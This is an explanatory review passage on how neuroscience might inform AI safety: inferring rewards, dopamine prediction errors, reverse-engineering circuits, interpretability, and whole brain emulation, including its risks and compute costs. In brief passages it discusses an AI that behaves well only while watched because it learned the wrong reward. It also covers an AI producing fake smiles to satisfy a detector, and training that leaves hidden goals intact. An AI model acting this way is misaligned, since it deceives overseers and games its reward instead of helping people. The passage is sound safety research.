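The crucial difference may not be in the wiring. The best-known difference between pair-forming voles and their relatives is where their brains have receptors for the neuropeptides oxytocin and vasopressin. E11 Bio's method would help because it can label molecules, but the receptor difference may also be misleading. In 2023, researchers reported that prairie voles bred without working oxytocin receptors still formed pairs. Maps can suggest which circuits to test, but finding the cause of a social motive still takes experiments on living animals.

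Marblestone also wants a map of the human steering subsystem. The human hypothalamus is about 4 cubic centimetres, or about 0.3% of the brain, but roughly eight times the volume of a whole mouse brain.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Mineault and colleagues describe another route, inverse reinforcement learning, which needs no wiring map. It starts with behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it, rather than starting with a reward and finding behaviour that earns it. This is difficult because many reward functions explain the same behaviour.

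Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between eating a treat and giving it to a friend, always in front of other people. The person might care about the friend or about looking generous:

| Choice | Reward if the motive is kindness | Reward if the motive is reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Eat the treat | 1 | 1 |
| Give it away in public | 2 | 2 |
| Give it away in private | 2 | 0 |

A common assumption is that people choose an option with reward R with a probability proportional to eᴿ, so they usually pick the better option but sometimes don't. In public, both motives then predict the same rate of giving:

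P(give) = e² / (e² + e¹) = 0.73

Even a million more observations in public wouldn't distinguish kindness from concern for reputation. In private, kindness still predicts 73%, while reputation predicts e⁰ / (e⁰ + e¹), or 27%. An AI system that learned the wrong reward function from the public choices could therefore behave well only while it was being watched.

Researchers could also observe private choices, but they can't observe every situation that matters. The motives they infer also depend on the rule they assume for how people choose. For example, someone who gives only 27% of the time might be kind but impulsive. Mineault and colleagues also say that current methods work only for small sets of possible situations.

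Recordings from the cortex don't easily resolve this kind of ambiguity, because networks trained for different objectives can predict the recordings about equally well. In a study the roadmap cites, a network trained to translate German into English predicted English speakers' brain responses to podcasts as well as one trained to predict the next word.

### What dopamine could add

Mineault and colleagues suggest working backwards from the activity of dopamine neurons. In the standard theory, these neurons report a reward prediction error:

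δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, V(s) is the future reward the brain expected beforehand, and V(s′) is the future reward it expects now. The factor γ makes later rewards count for less. If an animal unexpectedly receives juice worth 1, δ is 1. Once a light reliably predicts the juice, the animal already expects a reward of 1 when the juice arrives, so δ is 1 − 1 = 0. If the juice fails to arrive, δ is 0 − 1 = −1. From the 1990s onwards, Wolfram Schultz and others recorded this pattern in the dopamine neurons of monkeys, which fired in a burst in the first case, kept their usual rate in the second and fired less in the third.

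In principle, this could show whether a person's motive is kindness or reputation. Suppose the person is about to give the treat away and expects a reward of 2, but the onlookers leave just before the friend receives it. If the motive is kindness, the reward is still 2 and δ is 2 − 2 = 0. If it is reputation, the reward is 0 and δ is 0 − 2 = −2. A recording of the usual public exchange wouldn't help, because the outcome is expected and δ is 0 for either motive. Researchers would have to create surprises, much as they have to stimulate neurons to learn which one drives another.

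This works only if dopamine signals the error, and some recent experiments cast doubt on that. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues gave mice sips of sugar water at unpredictable times. The dopamine response grew with experience, whereas the standard theory predicts that it will stay about the same or shrink. The researchers propose that dopamine helps animals search their memory for the cause of an important event. In 2025 another group reported that dopamine in one part of the mouse striatum tracks how unexpected an action is, regardless of its value. Defenders of the standard theory reply that it can explain many of the disputed results if it includes more realistic assumptions about how animals represent time and context.

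Mineault and colleagues accept that dopamine neurons carry varied signals that depend on the animal's internal state, so researchers can't simply read the reward r from their firing. Researchers can also rarely record these neurons in people. Even a perfect reading would give the size of a reward without showing how the brain calculated it. Byrnes complains that neuroscientists have concentrated on how rewards change the learning system and neglected how the steering subsystem computes them.

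### Whether the drives would work in a machine

A reward circuit depends on input from the body. The mouse's parenting neurons respond to signals from real pups, and human social drives probably rely on faces, voices and touch. A developer would have to replace these inputs, perhaps with software that detects smiles, and a capable AI system might find ways to produce smiles without helping anyone. Human drives have a similar weakness. The roadmap notes that researchers have blamed the obesity epidemic partly on easily available, extremely palatable foods, which trigger a drive that evolved when food was scarcer.

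Many biological rewards fade as an animal satisfies a need, and Mineault and colleagues think this property could make AI safer. A simple model of this defines D as the squared distance from the body's ideal level and makes the reward equal to the reduction in D. If the ideal is 10 units of water and an animal has 4, drinking 2 units reduces D from 36 to 16, for a reward of 20. If it already has 10, drinking 2 more raises D from 0 to 4, for a reward of −4. An AI system rewarded this way for making paperclips would have no incentive to make more once it had made enough.

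But the authors also note that rewards from food never fade completely, because the body can store fat. They cite speculation that the brain processes money through the same pathway, which might help explain why some people never feel they have enough of it. Copying human rewards into an AI would therefore not guarantee that its ambitions were limited.

Development also shapes human motives. Drives change with age, and they act on children who spend years depending on other people. A Thought Assessor attaches a drive to whatever concepts best predict the innate signal, and those concepts vary with the learner's experience. An AI system with the same innate signals but a different upbringing could form a quite different idea of a friend.

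Humans also have drives that nobody would want in an AI system, and these may be hard to separate from the rest. In 2014 David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech stimulated one population of hypothalamic neurons in male mice. Weak stimulation led the mice to mount other mice, and stronger stimulation made them attack. Status-seeking can likewise be both useful and harmful. In Marblestone's podcast example, he corrects his mistake because he cares about a respected scientist's opinion. An AI system without that concern might ignore people's disapproval, while one with it might compete with people for rank.

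Proponents reply that they don't want to copy the whole set of drives. Byrnes proposes editing them before installing them, and Asterisk suggests imitating the brain's way of teaching itself without reproducing it exactly. Mineault and colleagues add that AI systems should have roles that complement ours, so they may need values different from ours. This goal is more reasonable but harder to achieve, because developers would have to predict what an edited set of drives would produce after years of learning. They could at least try the edits on small artificial agents first.

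Marblestone and Payne argue that AI needs better reward design because today's language models learn from people's ratings of their answers. This training improves outward behaviour but may leave hidden goals untouched, just as a person can cooperate without feeling empathy. But rewards modelled on the hypothalamus would also shape an AI system only through training, so the system could still learn goals that differ from the rewards. In Byrnes's own account, human goals come from a complicated interaction between innate drives and learned ideas.

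Much also depends on what kind of AI developers build. Byrnes expects the most powerful systems to learn continuously and plan by predicting the consequences of their actions. According to *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, such systems will have explicit reward functions whose design is critical to safety. Asterisk acknowledges that if large language models turn out to be sufficient, his model of the brain would be of little use to AI safety. This may slightly understate its relevance, since developers already use reinforcement learning to train language models, though those models start from human text instead of learning from scratch.

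Marblestone told Patel that the work would not be very relevant if AI transforms the world within a few years. In December 2025, he guessed that this would take closer to ten years. The proposed mapping project would take five years, and researchers would still need time to work out what the circuits do.

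## What complete wiring does and does not explain

Even a complete map of the circuits behind human motives, with every missing parameter filled in, might not show how those circuits work. AI researchers already face this problem with artificial networks. They can read every weight, record every unit's activity and repeat any run exactly, which is more than any connectome offers. Yet *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) cites Gao and Ganguli's observation that most of these researchers would accept that they do not understand the networks they can simulate.

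When a brain recording makes no sense, researchers can blame neuromodulators or input from a region they did not record. Nothing in an artificial network is hidden in this way, so Lindsay (2022) argues in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* that a failure to explain one suggests neuroscience's methods of analysis are also at fault. Lindsay's idea of an explanation is close to Marr's algorithmic level. It is a short account of the steps that turn inputs into outputs, and it also predicts the results of new experiments.

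### Neuroscience applied to a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried standard neuroscience methods on a system that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and Commodore 64 computers. A team of enthusiasts had photographed the chip's silicon and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors. Each transistor is a switch that follows the same known rule, so the wiring was enough to simulate the chip and start the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

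Engineers describe such a chip as a hierarchy. Transistors form logic gates, and gates form larger parts such as adders and the registers that store numbers. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the parts that carry it out. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the methods would lead them towards this description.

| Method | What it found | Why it fell short |
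|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several "cell types", such as transistors that hold a stored value | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Disabling transistors one at a time | 1,560 that every game needed and 186 that only one game needed | No transistor is specialised for a game |
| Tuning curves, which relate a unit's activity to a stimulus | Some transistors strongly tuned to the brightness of the latest pixel | These transistors do not directly control brightness |
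| Correlations among 64 transistors | Weak links between pairs but strong overall coordination, as in brains | The pattern does not show what the transistors do |
| Average activity in each region | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity helps predict another's future | Some real influences between parts of the chip | It missed a real influence in *Pitfall* |
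| Reducing all the activity to six signals | Signals that matched the chip's clock and its switch between reading and writing memory | They do not show how the chip processes instructions |

Jonas and Kording disabled a transistor by forcing it permanently on, then checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. A transistor might help an adder carry a one to the next digit. If only *Donkey Kong* needs that carry while starting up, disabling the transistor will crash only *Donkey Kong*. Someone who knew nothing about adders might call this the *Donkey Kong* transistor, and would not know whether a fourth game needed it.

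The six signals are a subtler case because they correctly showed that the chip has a clock. Neuroscientists who find a similar match between brain activity and some variable often conclude that the variable matters to the brain's function. But a person could discover the clock this way and still not know that the chip follows instructions.

Jonas and Kording needed the chip's wiring to build their simulation, so they don't dismiss connectomics. Someone could run the simulation without understanding the chip's design, as Sandberg and Bostrom expected of brain emulations. But this was possible only because the behaviour of every transistor was known, which is not true of every neuron.

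They also suggest that running one operation repeatedly would have made the damage experiments easier to interpret, and that they would have known what to look for with a theory that predicted adders. They would also have liked methods that search explicitly for a hierarchy.

### Whether brains are easier to analyse than chips

Jonas and Kording see little reason to expect the methods to work better on brains than on the chip, though they accept that the differences between the two call for caution. Brains are slower than chips, do far more in parallel, and evolved rather than being designed by a small team of engineers. But in several ways the chip should have been the easier case. It has a few thousand parts of one type and behaves the same way every time, and researchers can change any part of it.

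Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, replies that a damaged chip usually either runs or crashes, while an animal with a small brain lesion often behaves slightly differently, which gives researchers more to work with. Benster's example is a study by Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues, who recorded nearly all the neurons of zebrafish larvae while moving stripes prompted the fish to swim, then destroyed small groups of cells with a laser. Some results were as expected, such as weaker swimming after damage to cells involved in arousal. But damage to an area thought to be important for swimming made the fish swim more often.

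Graded effects can also be harder to interpret. *Neurobiological reduction* points out that other cells may compensate for a loss, that different circuits may do the same job, and that feedback spreads a disturbance to distant regions. All of this would make it harder to interpret even a perfectly precise lesion. The chip lacks the plasticity that lets a brain compensate.

Benster's other suggestion, to set the inputs of a small part of the chip and measure its outputs, is more promising. Jonas and Kording never did this. An experimenter could use it to work out how a transistor behaves, then identify the logic gates, then the adders, and finally use the wiring to see how the adders fit together. Vladimirov's group did something similar in the fish by stimulating small groups of neurons and recording the rest. But this procedure requires parts with clear boundaries, and nobody knows whether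 brains divide up as neatly as chips do.

*Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits* takes up Jonas and Kording's challenge with the fly's compass circuit, which has fewer than a hundred neurons, and seems to meet it. Its author simplified the measured wiring to its effective structure, then used optimisation to find connection strengths that let the circuit hold a heading. An engineer could adapt the resulting description for a robot. This was a favourable case because the author knew what the circuit does and had a theory, the ring attractor, of how it might do it. Researchers have neither for most circuits in a mammal's cortex.

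### What AI researchers borrowed, and what went back

Lindsay considers artificial networks a fairer test of neuroscience methods than a chip. Their units add up weighted inputs, roughly as neurons do, and their solutions come from training, not from a designer. Lindsay also sees an advantage in nobody knowing the right explanation beforehand, because an analyst who knows the answer can mistake that knowledge for a result. In *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, Barrett, Morcos and Macke argue that neuroscience and AI share the problem of how to analyse what a network represents.

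Interpretability, the study of how AI models work inside, has taken several methods from neuroscience. Researchers look for the inputs that most strongly activate a unit, much as neuroscientists measure tuning curves. In ablation, they remove units to see what the network can no longer do. They train simple classifiers, called probes, to find out what information a population of units contains. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends combining these kinds of evidence, because neuroscientists learned that the responses of single neurons are often not enough to explain a computation.

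Sparse coding is a more mathematical loan. It describes a pattern of activity h as a sum of features dₖ, each with a strength aₖ, and chooses both to minimise

|h − Σ aₖdₖ|² + λ Σ |aₖ|

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises the use of many features at once, so most of the strengths end up at or near zero. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied this idea to patches of natural photographs and obtained features resembling the edges that neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to most strongly. Since 2023, researchers have similarly used networks called sparse autoencoders to find features in language models. Single units in these models often respond to several unrelated things, but the extracted features are often easier to interpret. Researchers who searched for a global workspace in Claude in 2026 borrowed a theory from neuroscience as well as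 methods.

Some findings have already changed how neuroscientists see their own methods. In The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?*, Lindsay describes her team's search for "grandmother neurons", cells that respond only to one person or thing. They found such units in an image-recognition network, but the units were unrelated to how well the network identified things overall. Other studies she reviews found that strong selectivity in single units can accompany worse performance. Neuroscientists long recorded one cell at a time because they had no alternative, and this may have led them to overestimate how much they can learn from what a single cell responds to.

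Ablation has worked better. Katharina Dobs and colleagues trained a network to recognise 450 types of object and 1,700 celebrities. Removing some of its units damaged face recognition but not object recognition, and removing others did the reverse, although nobody had designed the network to separate the two. When the team trained a network on food as well, it also developed separate units for food. This surprised them because they knew of no such specialisation in the brain, but other groups have since reported areas of human visual cortex that respond selectively to food.

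### Finding the smallest circuit that still walks

In 2023 Arthur Conmy and colleagues published a method for automatically finding the part of a language model responsible for a particular behaviour. In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) pursue the same goal in models built from fly connectomes. They look for small sets of neurons that still produce a behaviour after the researchers remove everything else from the model.

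Mahdavi and colleagues run their main test on a simulation of walking by Pugliese and colleagues, which has 4,604 neurons from the male nerve cord. Stimulating one descending neuron, DNg100, makes the model's 144 motor neurons produce a rhythm. Pugliese's group had already found that the model still produces the rhythm with only three other neurons. Mahdavi and colleagues always keep DNg100 and the motor neurons, which they call the interface, because otherwise a search could succeed by deleting the behaviour it is meant to preserve. That leaves 4,459 neurons to search.

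They measure the damage from a removal as

D = average of max(0, q − q′)

where q is the intact model's rhythm score, from 0 to 1, and q′ is the reduced model's. A set of neurons passes if D is at most 0.05 and few runs lose the rhythm altogether.

Testing the neurons one at a time would take thousands of simulations. The more successful of their two search methods on this model starts by removing all 4,459 at once. When the rhythm fails, it divides the neurons into groups and tries removing each group. It discards any group whose removal preserves the rhythm and subdivides the rest. The rhythm may survive the loss of either of two groups but not both, so the search also tests removing them together. In five of seven attempts, it reduced the model to three neurons besides the interface, using 66 to 97 simulations. Three of those five attempts found Pugliese's three neurons, and the other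 two kept neuron 86 in place of one of them.

The team then tested the candidates on 32 new sets of model parameters:

| Neurons kept besides the interface | Damage (D) | Runs with an adequate rhythm, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.912 | 0 |
| Pugliese's three | 0.017 | 32 |
| Any one or two of the three | 0.912 | 0 |
| Three chosen at random | 0.912 | 0 |
| The three, with one swapped for the same type of cell on the other side | 0.912 | 0 |
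| Two of the three, plus neuron 86 | 0.078 | 31 |
| All three, plus neuron 86 | 0.0004 | 32 |

With only the three neurons left, the model can't lose any of them. But neuron 86 can largely replace one of the three, so whether that one is necessary depends on which other neurons remain and how much damage counts as failure. The averages also hide variation between runs. With Pugliese's three neurons, D reached 0.332 in the worst run, and adding neuron 86 reduced that to 0.004.

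The answer also changes with the behaviour. Mahdavi and colleagues repeated the search with a different goal, which was for at least half the usual share of motor neurons to oscillate. Not counting the interface, the solution for the original goal had ten neurons and the new one had four. The difference in size means little because the new goal was easier, but one of the four neurons was not in the original solution.

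### Clamping, blocking and deleting

Experiments like these depend on what "removing" a neuron means. Clamping holds its activity at a fixed value. Blocking its outgoing synapses leaves it active but stops it from sending signals through them. Deleting it takes it out of the system.

Suppose neuron A fires steadily at 10 spikes a second and inhibits neuron B, which fires at 2 but would fire at 12 without that inhibition. Clamping A's rate at zero raises B's to 12. Clamping it at 10 changes nothing, so A looks irrelevant, and clamping it at 20 silences B. Blocking A's chemical synapses also raises B's rate to 12, but A can still pass current to other cells through gap junctions. Deleting A stops that current too, and in an animal the surviving cells may then adapt.

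Jonas and Kording "lesioned" transistors by clamping them on, so their results don't show what would happen if the transistors were missing. Mahdavi and colleagues clamp neurons to zero and cut their connections. They say they will compare this with blocking synapses but don't report the comparison, so it is unclear how much their circuits depend on the choice of method.

### What a sufficient circuit explains

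Mahdavi and colleagues also searched a model of the whole male nervous system, which has 176,422 neurons. The interface was all 17,937 sensory neurons and 815 motor neurons, and they tried to preserve the motor neurons' response when every sensory neuron was stimulated. The interface alone gave a D of 0.746. Adding 93 neurons reduced D to 0.462, while the best of 12 random selections of 788 neurons reached 0.621. The reduced model passes only because the limit for this result was 0.5, and it is still a poor copy of the original.

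A separate model of part of the nerve cord shows how such a search can mislead. The search removed every neuron outside the interface with little effect on the response, but only because the interface alone reproduced 95% of it. A claim that a behaviour needs few neurons therefore means little without the score for the interface alone.

Even a good result is a limited kind of explanation. A list of the transistors that *Donkey Kong* needs to start would not mention adders or instructions, and the three walking neurons don't by themselves reveal how the rhythm arises. Comparing removals gives some clues. For two neurons i and j, Mahdavi and colleagues calculate

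γ = D(both removed) + D(neither removed) − D(i removed) − D(j removed)

For two of the three walking neurons, γ is 0.912 + 0.017 − 0.912 − 0.912, or about −0.9. Losing either one destroys the rhythm, so losing both does no further harm. That would happen if one passed its signal to the other, though the team warns that the number doesn't prove it. If either neuron could sustain the rhythm alone, D would stay near zero until both were removed, so single lesions would not reveal the pair, and γ would be about +0.9.

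The benchmark is also circular, as Mahdavi and colleagues acknowledge, because Pugliese's group found the three neurons with the same simulator and the same goal. Recovering them shows that the search works, but it does not show that a real fly walks this way. The missing physiology could change the result.

### Small brains as test cases for AI safety

Safety researchers want to explain why an AI model behaves as it does, partly to predict what it will do in untested situations. A convincing but false explanation could be worse than none. Lindsay warns that complex networks are hard to understand but easy to invent stories about, and proposes testing an explanation by using it to predict the effect of a new intervention and then carrying out that intervention.

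Mineault and colleagues also want researchers to apply interpretability tools to brains, and a mapped fly brain would be a useful place to test them. Researchers could give analysts the wiring and simulated activity of the compass circuit without saying what it does, and see whether a method helps them identify it as a compass. As a control, they could include a rewired version that can't hold a heading. If the method found an equally persuasive compass in the control, its explanations would be unreliable.

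Researchers would then have to test the explanation in living flies. Sufficiency is hard to test directly, because nobody can silence thousands of neurons in a fly and see whether the remaining few still make it walk. A more practical test would use the explanation to predict what happens when one type of neuron is silenced in the intact model, check that prediction in the simulation, and then repeat the experiment in a fly with optogenetics. If the prediction fails in the simulation, the explanation is probably wrong; if it holds there but fails in the fly, the model is probably wrong.

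Researchers studying an AI model need only the simulation step, because the network they analyse is the system they want to understand. Developing explanation methods on artificial networks is therefore cheaper and involves fewer confounding factors. A fly brain is a harder test for methods that already work on artificial networks, because its circuits evolved without the training procedures or standard designs that AI models share.

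## Emulated humans as a route to safer AI

Safety researchers want explanations of AI systems partly because they have few other grounds for trusting them. But we often know which people to trust without knowing how their brains work, so a faithful copy of a trustworthy person might be safe to rely on even if nobody could explain how it works.

### The argument and its versions

*Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) assumes that an emulation would start with the original person's memories, personality and values, and concludes that researchers should choose the first person to emulate very carefully. In 2017 Eth wrote that emulation was probably the best path to safe artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task), especially if researchers copy unusually moral people. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), which summarises Eth's paper,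 also describes a weaker version of the argument for "neuromorphic" AI, which imitates the brain's design without copying a particular brain. Such a system might share our drives, so developers could use their knowledge of people to anticipate dangers and plan its training.

Emulations might also be a step towards some other kind of AI. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon argues that a world with emulations would not be a stable end state but that emulations might help to build safe AI. Emulated researchers might think faster than biological ones, and developers could run many copies of the best. In a 2010 paper, Shulman suggested that groups of related copies might cooperate unusually well because individual copies would be willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared goal.

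Faster thinking speeds up only the part of research that consists of thinking. If a share f of a project's time goes on waiting for experiments, and emulations think s times faster than people, the whole project speeds up by

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

If f is 0.3 and s is 10, the project finishes about 2.7 times sooner. Even with infinitely fast researchers, it would finish only about 3.3 times sooner.

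Extra copies can share out a large task, but they are poor at checking each other's work because they have the same blind spots. If one copy's judgements have an error variance of σ², and any two copies' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average judgement of n copies has a variance of

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If the errors of any two copies of an emulated person have a correlation of 0.8, averaging the judgments of a thousand copies still leaves about 80% of the error variance of a single copy. A team that wanted independent opinions would have to emulate several different people.

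### Whether humans are safe enough to copy

*Uploading Brain into Computer* argues that emulation will inevitably lead to superintelligence, because an emulated mind would have perfect memory and could process in a fraction of a second what takes us hours. Neither advantage is certain, since a faithful copy of a human brain would also copy its forgetfulness, and its speed would depend on the hardware. But if an emulation did become far more capable than any person, the good conduct of the person it was copied from would be weaker evidence of how it would behave. *AGI Safety Literature Review* similarly says that an emulated brain may be less moral than the original because its environment and abilities are so different.

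*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) presents both sides through a thought experiment in which a company, OpenMind, has emulated flies, mice and monkeys and is preparing to emulate a human. Some people in the story are reassured because humans have mostly taught human values to human brains without catastrophe. A small safety community replies that emulations could threaten us as our species threatened less capable hominids.

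The human track record is less reassuring than it looks, because it comes from people of roughly equal ability who age, die and depend on others, and whose neighbours can outvote or arrest them. An emulation that could copy itself would escape most of these limits. People who have held nearly unchecked power are a closer comparison, and their record is much worse.

Supporters can answer that an emulation only has to be safer than the alternative. *AGI Safety Literature Review* leaves open whether any other approach will provide mathematical guarantees that deserve more trust than an emulation. The supporters' argument was reasonable in 2018, when the alternative was mostly hypothetical. But today's language models also absorb a great deal about human values from text, and developers can gather years of evidence about their behaviour before anyone has an emulation to compare them with.

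Mineault and colleagues propose copying only selected human traits, which would avoid this problem. But researchers would then have to understand those traits, and the main attraction of emulation is that they could copy good character without understanding it. An engineer who knew which circuits produce cooperation might build the trait into an ordinary AI system without needing an emulation.

### Whether the copy would behave like the original

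OpenMind's engineers expect to remove cognitive faults by trial and error, adjusting the connectome and other parameters until the emulation works. Real engineers would probably have to do the same, which would weaken the claim that the emulation inherits its original's values. As the crab and lobster circuits show, many sets of parameters can produce the same behaviour in normal conditions but different behaviour when conditions change. Engineers would stop adjusting when the emulation talked and acted normally in their tests, but its behaviour under great temptation or stress, which matters most for safety, would be the hardest to test.

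Small physical errors in an emulation could affect its character without making it incoherent. Alcohol, for example, changes how certain receptors work but leaves the brain's wiring intact, and drunk people can hold a conversation even though their judgement and restraint are impaired.

Errors in how the emulation learns could be worse because they accumulate. Suppose a faulty learning rule changes some trait, such as patience, by 0.1% of its normal level per day. The rule would tend to push the same way every day, so the trait would shift by about 37% in a year (0.1% × 365), compared with typically about 2% (0.1% × √365) if the changes were random in direction. A week-long test would show a shift of less than 1%.

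Developers could leave out long-term learning, which most current models also lack. The emulation could not then form lasting memories, so it would make a poor researcher.

It would also be hard to check a human emulation against the original person. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that single-cell recordings of a whole human brain will probably never be possible, and they warn that matching behaviour doesn't confirm that an emulation has the right internal mechanisms. Scanning destroys the brain, so nobody could ask the original person new questions afterwards. Investigators would have to rely on earlier recordings and tests, and on the judgement of people who knew the person.

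Another uncertainty is how accurately the body would have to be simulated, which Zanichelli and colleagues leave open. Hormones and metabolism influence temperament, which is one reason to simulate the original body in detail. But people can lose limbs or have organs replaced without becoming someone else. For safety, the body's accuracy matters most where it affects moods and drives, because an emulation could keep all of the original person's memories and still be more aggressive.

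### Stolen copies, and what people would owe an emulation

Even a perfect copy could be stolen, and the thief could alter it, threaten it or deceive it about where it was. The thief could also save its state, try to persuade it to do something harmful, and restore the saved version after each failure, so the emulation wouldn't remember earlier attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts works is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A person who resists manipulation very well in ordinary life could therefore still be a security risk as software.

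Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that the danger depends on computer security. Developing the technology openly seems to make it safer if people can secure the computers that run emulations, but openness may be more dangerous if computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure. They tentatively favour open methods and open-source software because they see some reasons to think that security is achievable. OpenMind takes a more closed approach, training and testing its emulations in a high-security laboratory.

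Confinement, repeated testing and edits to a mind are standard proposals for controlling AI, but they raise ethical problems if the mind belongs to a person. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* examines this conflict. It assumes that developers can do wrong without causing harm, for example by taking undue moral risks that happen to turn out well. On that view, OpenMind could still have acted wrongly even if it later discovered that its emulation had felt nothing.

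Nobody knows whether an emulation would feel anything. *Replication Ethics* (2017) notes that a working emulation would be certain to be conscious only if consciousness depends purely on how a system functions, and that even a conscious emulation might not be the same person as the original. For animals, Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) proposes a principle of analogy, under which researchers would judge the treatment of a virtual animal by comparison with a real one. If developers extended this principle to humans, they would need an emulation's consent before copying, editing or deleting it, and so would lose some of the control that made an emulation seem safer than a human with the same power.

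### Spillover into brain-inspired AI

Research towards emulation could make AI more dangerous before it produced an emulated person. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom warned that this research might first lead to neuromorphic AI, built by people who had learned enough from the brain to imitate its intelligence but not enough to reproduce its values. *AGI Safety Literature Review* also says that such a system could be less safe than an emulation, because it might lack the safeguards of an exact copy.

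Bostrom also pointed out that an emulation would not end the danger from AI, because someone would probably still build AI afterwards. The world would face two risky transitions. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is a if AI comes first. If emulation comes first, let e be the risk from the emulations themselves and b the remaining risk when AI follows. If n is the risk from neuromorphic AI, and a push for emulation reaches its goal with probability q but otherwise produces neuromorphic AI, the total risk is

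q × [1 − (1 − e)(1 − b)] + (1 − q) × n

Suppose, purely for illustration, that e is 5%, b is 10%, n is 30% and a is 20%. The part in square brackets is then 14.5%, which is less than a, so emulation looks better than AI alone. But the push for emulation lowers the total risk only if q is above about 65%. The disagreement over spillover is largely about how large q is.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that the research could expose dangerous brain algorithms, and that even the connectome data would be hard to share safely. It allows that an emulation project might be worth racing to finish if another group had already worked out the algorithms but not yet built a dangerous AI with them, since the project would then reveal little more. The case would also be weaker if AI developers could make little use of partial emulations.

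Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* gives the opposite view. It reports that Randal Koene, who founded the organisation to promote emulation, and Anders Sandberg concluded in a discussion that emulation work may not help AI research much. Researchers could in principle reproduce the brain's parts without knowing what algorithm those parts carry out. Carboncopies adds that if some danger is unavoidable, it may be better to face it early, while AI is more manageable.

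This reply is strongest for parts that researchers can measure one at a time, such as a neuron's response to an input. It is weaker for learning, because nobody can watch all of a synapse's molecular machinery in an intact brain for weeks. If researchers have to fill that gap with a theory of how the brain learns, they will need to discover much of what AI developers would like to know. Recent AI progress has owed little to detailed brain data, which is some reassurance. The risk of spillover is therefore probably small today, but it would grow if emulation research succeeded.

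### How much computing a mammal's brain would need

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating one mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second) and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. The low figures are for point neurons, and the high figures are for neurons with five electrical compartments. Multiplying these figures by the number of neurons gives the first two rows of the table, where a petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ operations per second. The third row is the memory divided by 288 gigabytes, the capacity of a Blackwell Ultra, one of the largest graphics processors (GPUs) when the estimate appeared.

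| | Mouse, 70 million neurons | Human, 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Computing speed | 0.02–0.28 petaFLOP/s | 26–344 petaFLOP/s |
| Memory | 1.05–2.1 terabytes | 1.3–2.6 petabytes |
| GPUs needed to hold it | 4–8 | about 4,500–9,000 |

The human column assumes that a human neuron needs as much computing as a mouse neuron. By these figures, a mouse brain would fit in a single server, and memory would be a tighter limit than speed. The supercomputer El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory and runs at 1,740 petaFLOP/s, so it could hold two to four emulated people. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a typical machine in this class costs $600 million, or $150–300 million in hardware per emulated person. Running thousands of emulated safety researchers would require much cheaper hardware or a much simpler model of the brain.

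The speed estimates are also optimistic about how much computation synapses need. The human neocortex alone has about 164 trillion synapses, and conventional software updates each one about 10,000 times a second. Even at one operation per update, that would require 1.6 exaFLOP/s, nearly five times the top of the range in the table. Software that updates a synapse only when a spike arrives could reduce the load by orders of magnitude, although the reduction is smaller when many neurons are active at once.

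Neither end of the range includes long-term learning, neuromodulation or glia, and Zanichelli and colleagues stress that the upper figures are not a true maximum. They also cite the 2008 roadmap's estimates for a human brain, which ran from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s depending on how much detail an emulation needs. No foreseeable computer could reach the upper end of those estimates.

Moving data between chips may be a harder problem than arithmetic. Over the past two decades, peak computing speed has roughly tripled every two years, while every two years memory bandwidth has grown only 1.6-fold and bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold. After ten more years at those rates, chips would calculate about 240 times faster but exchange data only about 5 times faster. Slow communication also limits how quickly an emulation could think. If the software simulates the brain in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, running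 it at ten times human speed leaves 10 microseconds for each step, including any messages between thousands of chips.

### What the largest simulations have shown

In 2024 a group at Fudan University in China published a simulation with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain, and 47.8 trillion synapses. It used 14,012 GPUs and ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. Nobody has mapped a human connectome, so the researchers inferred the connections from brain scans that show the paths of large bundles of fibres. Asimov Press reports that the scans came from one of the researchers, and that the simulation covered about five minutes of brain activity.

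After the team adjusted the model to match fMRI data, the correlation between simulated and real signals was above 0.98 in the regions that received the input and 0.75 across the cortex. So a very large model can fit coarse measurements, but the fit is only weak evidence that the individual neurons behave correctly, because fMRI can't distinguish them.

A simulation of the mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku is smaller but much more detailed. According to SciTechDaily, it contains nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions, and represents the branches of each neuron. The team took the biological details from the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and connections. The simulation falls short of even a minimal brain emulation because there is no synapse-level map of a whole mouse cortex to base it on, and it includes only about 14% of the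 neurons in a mouse brain.

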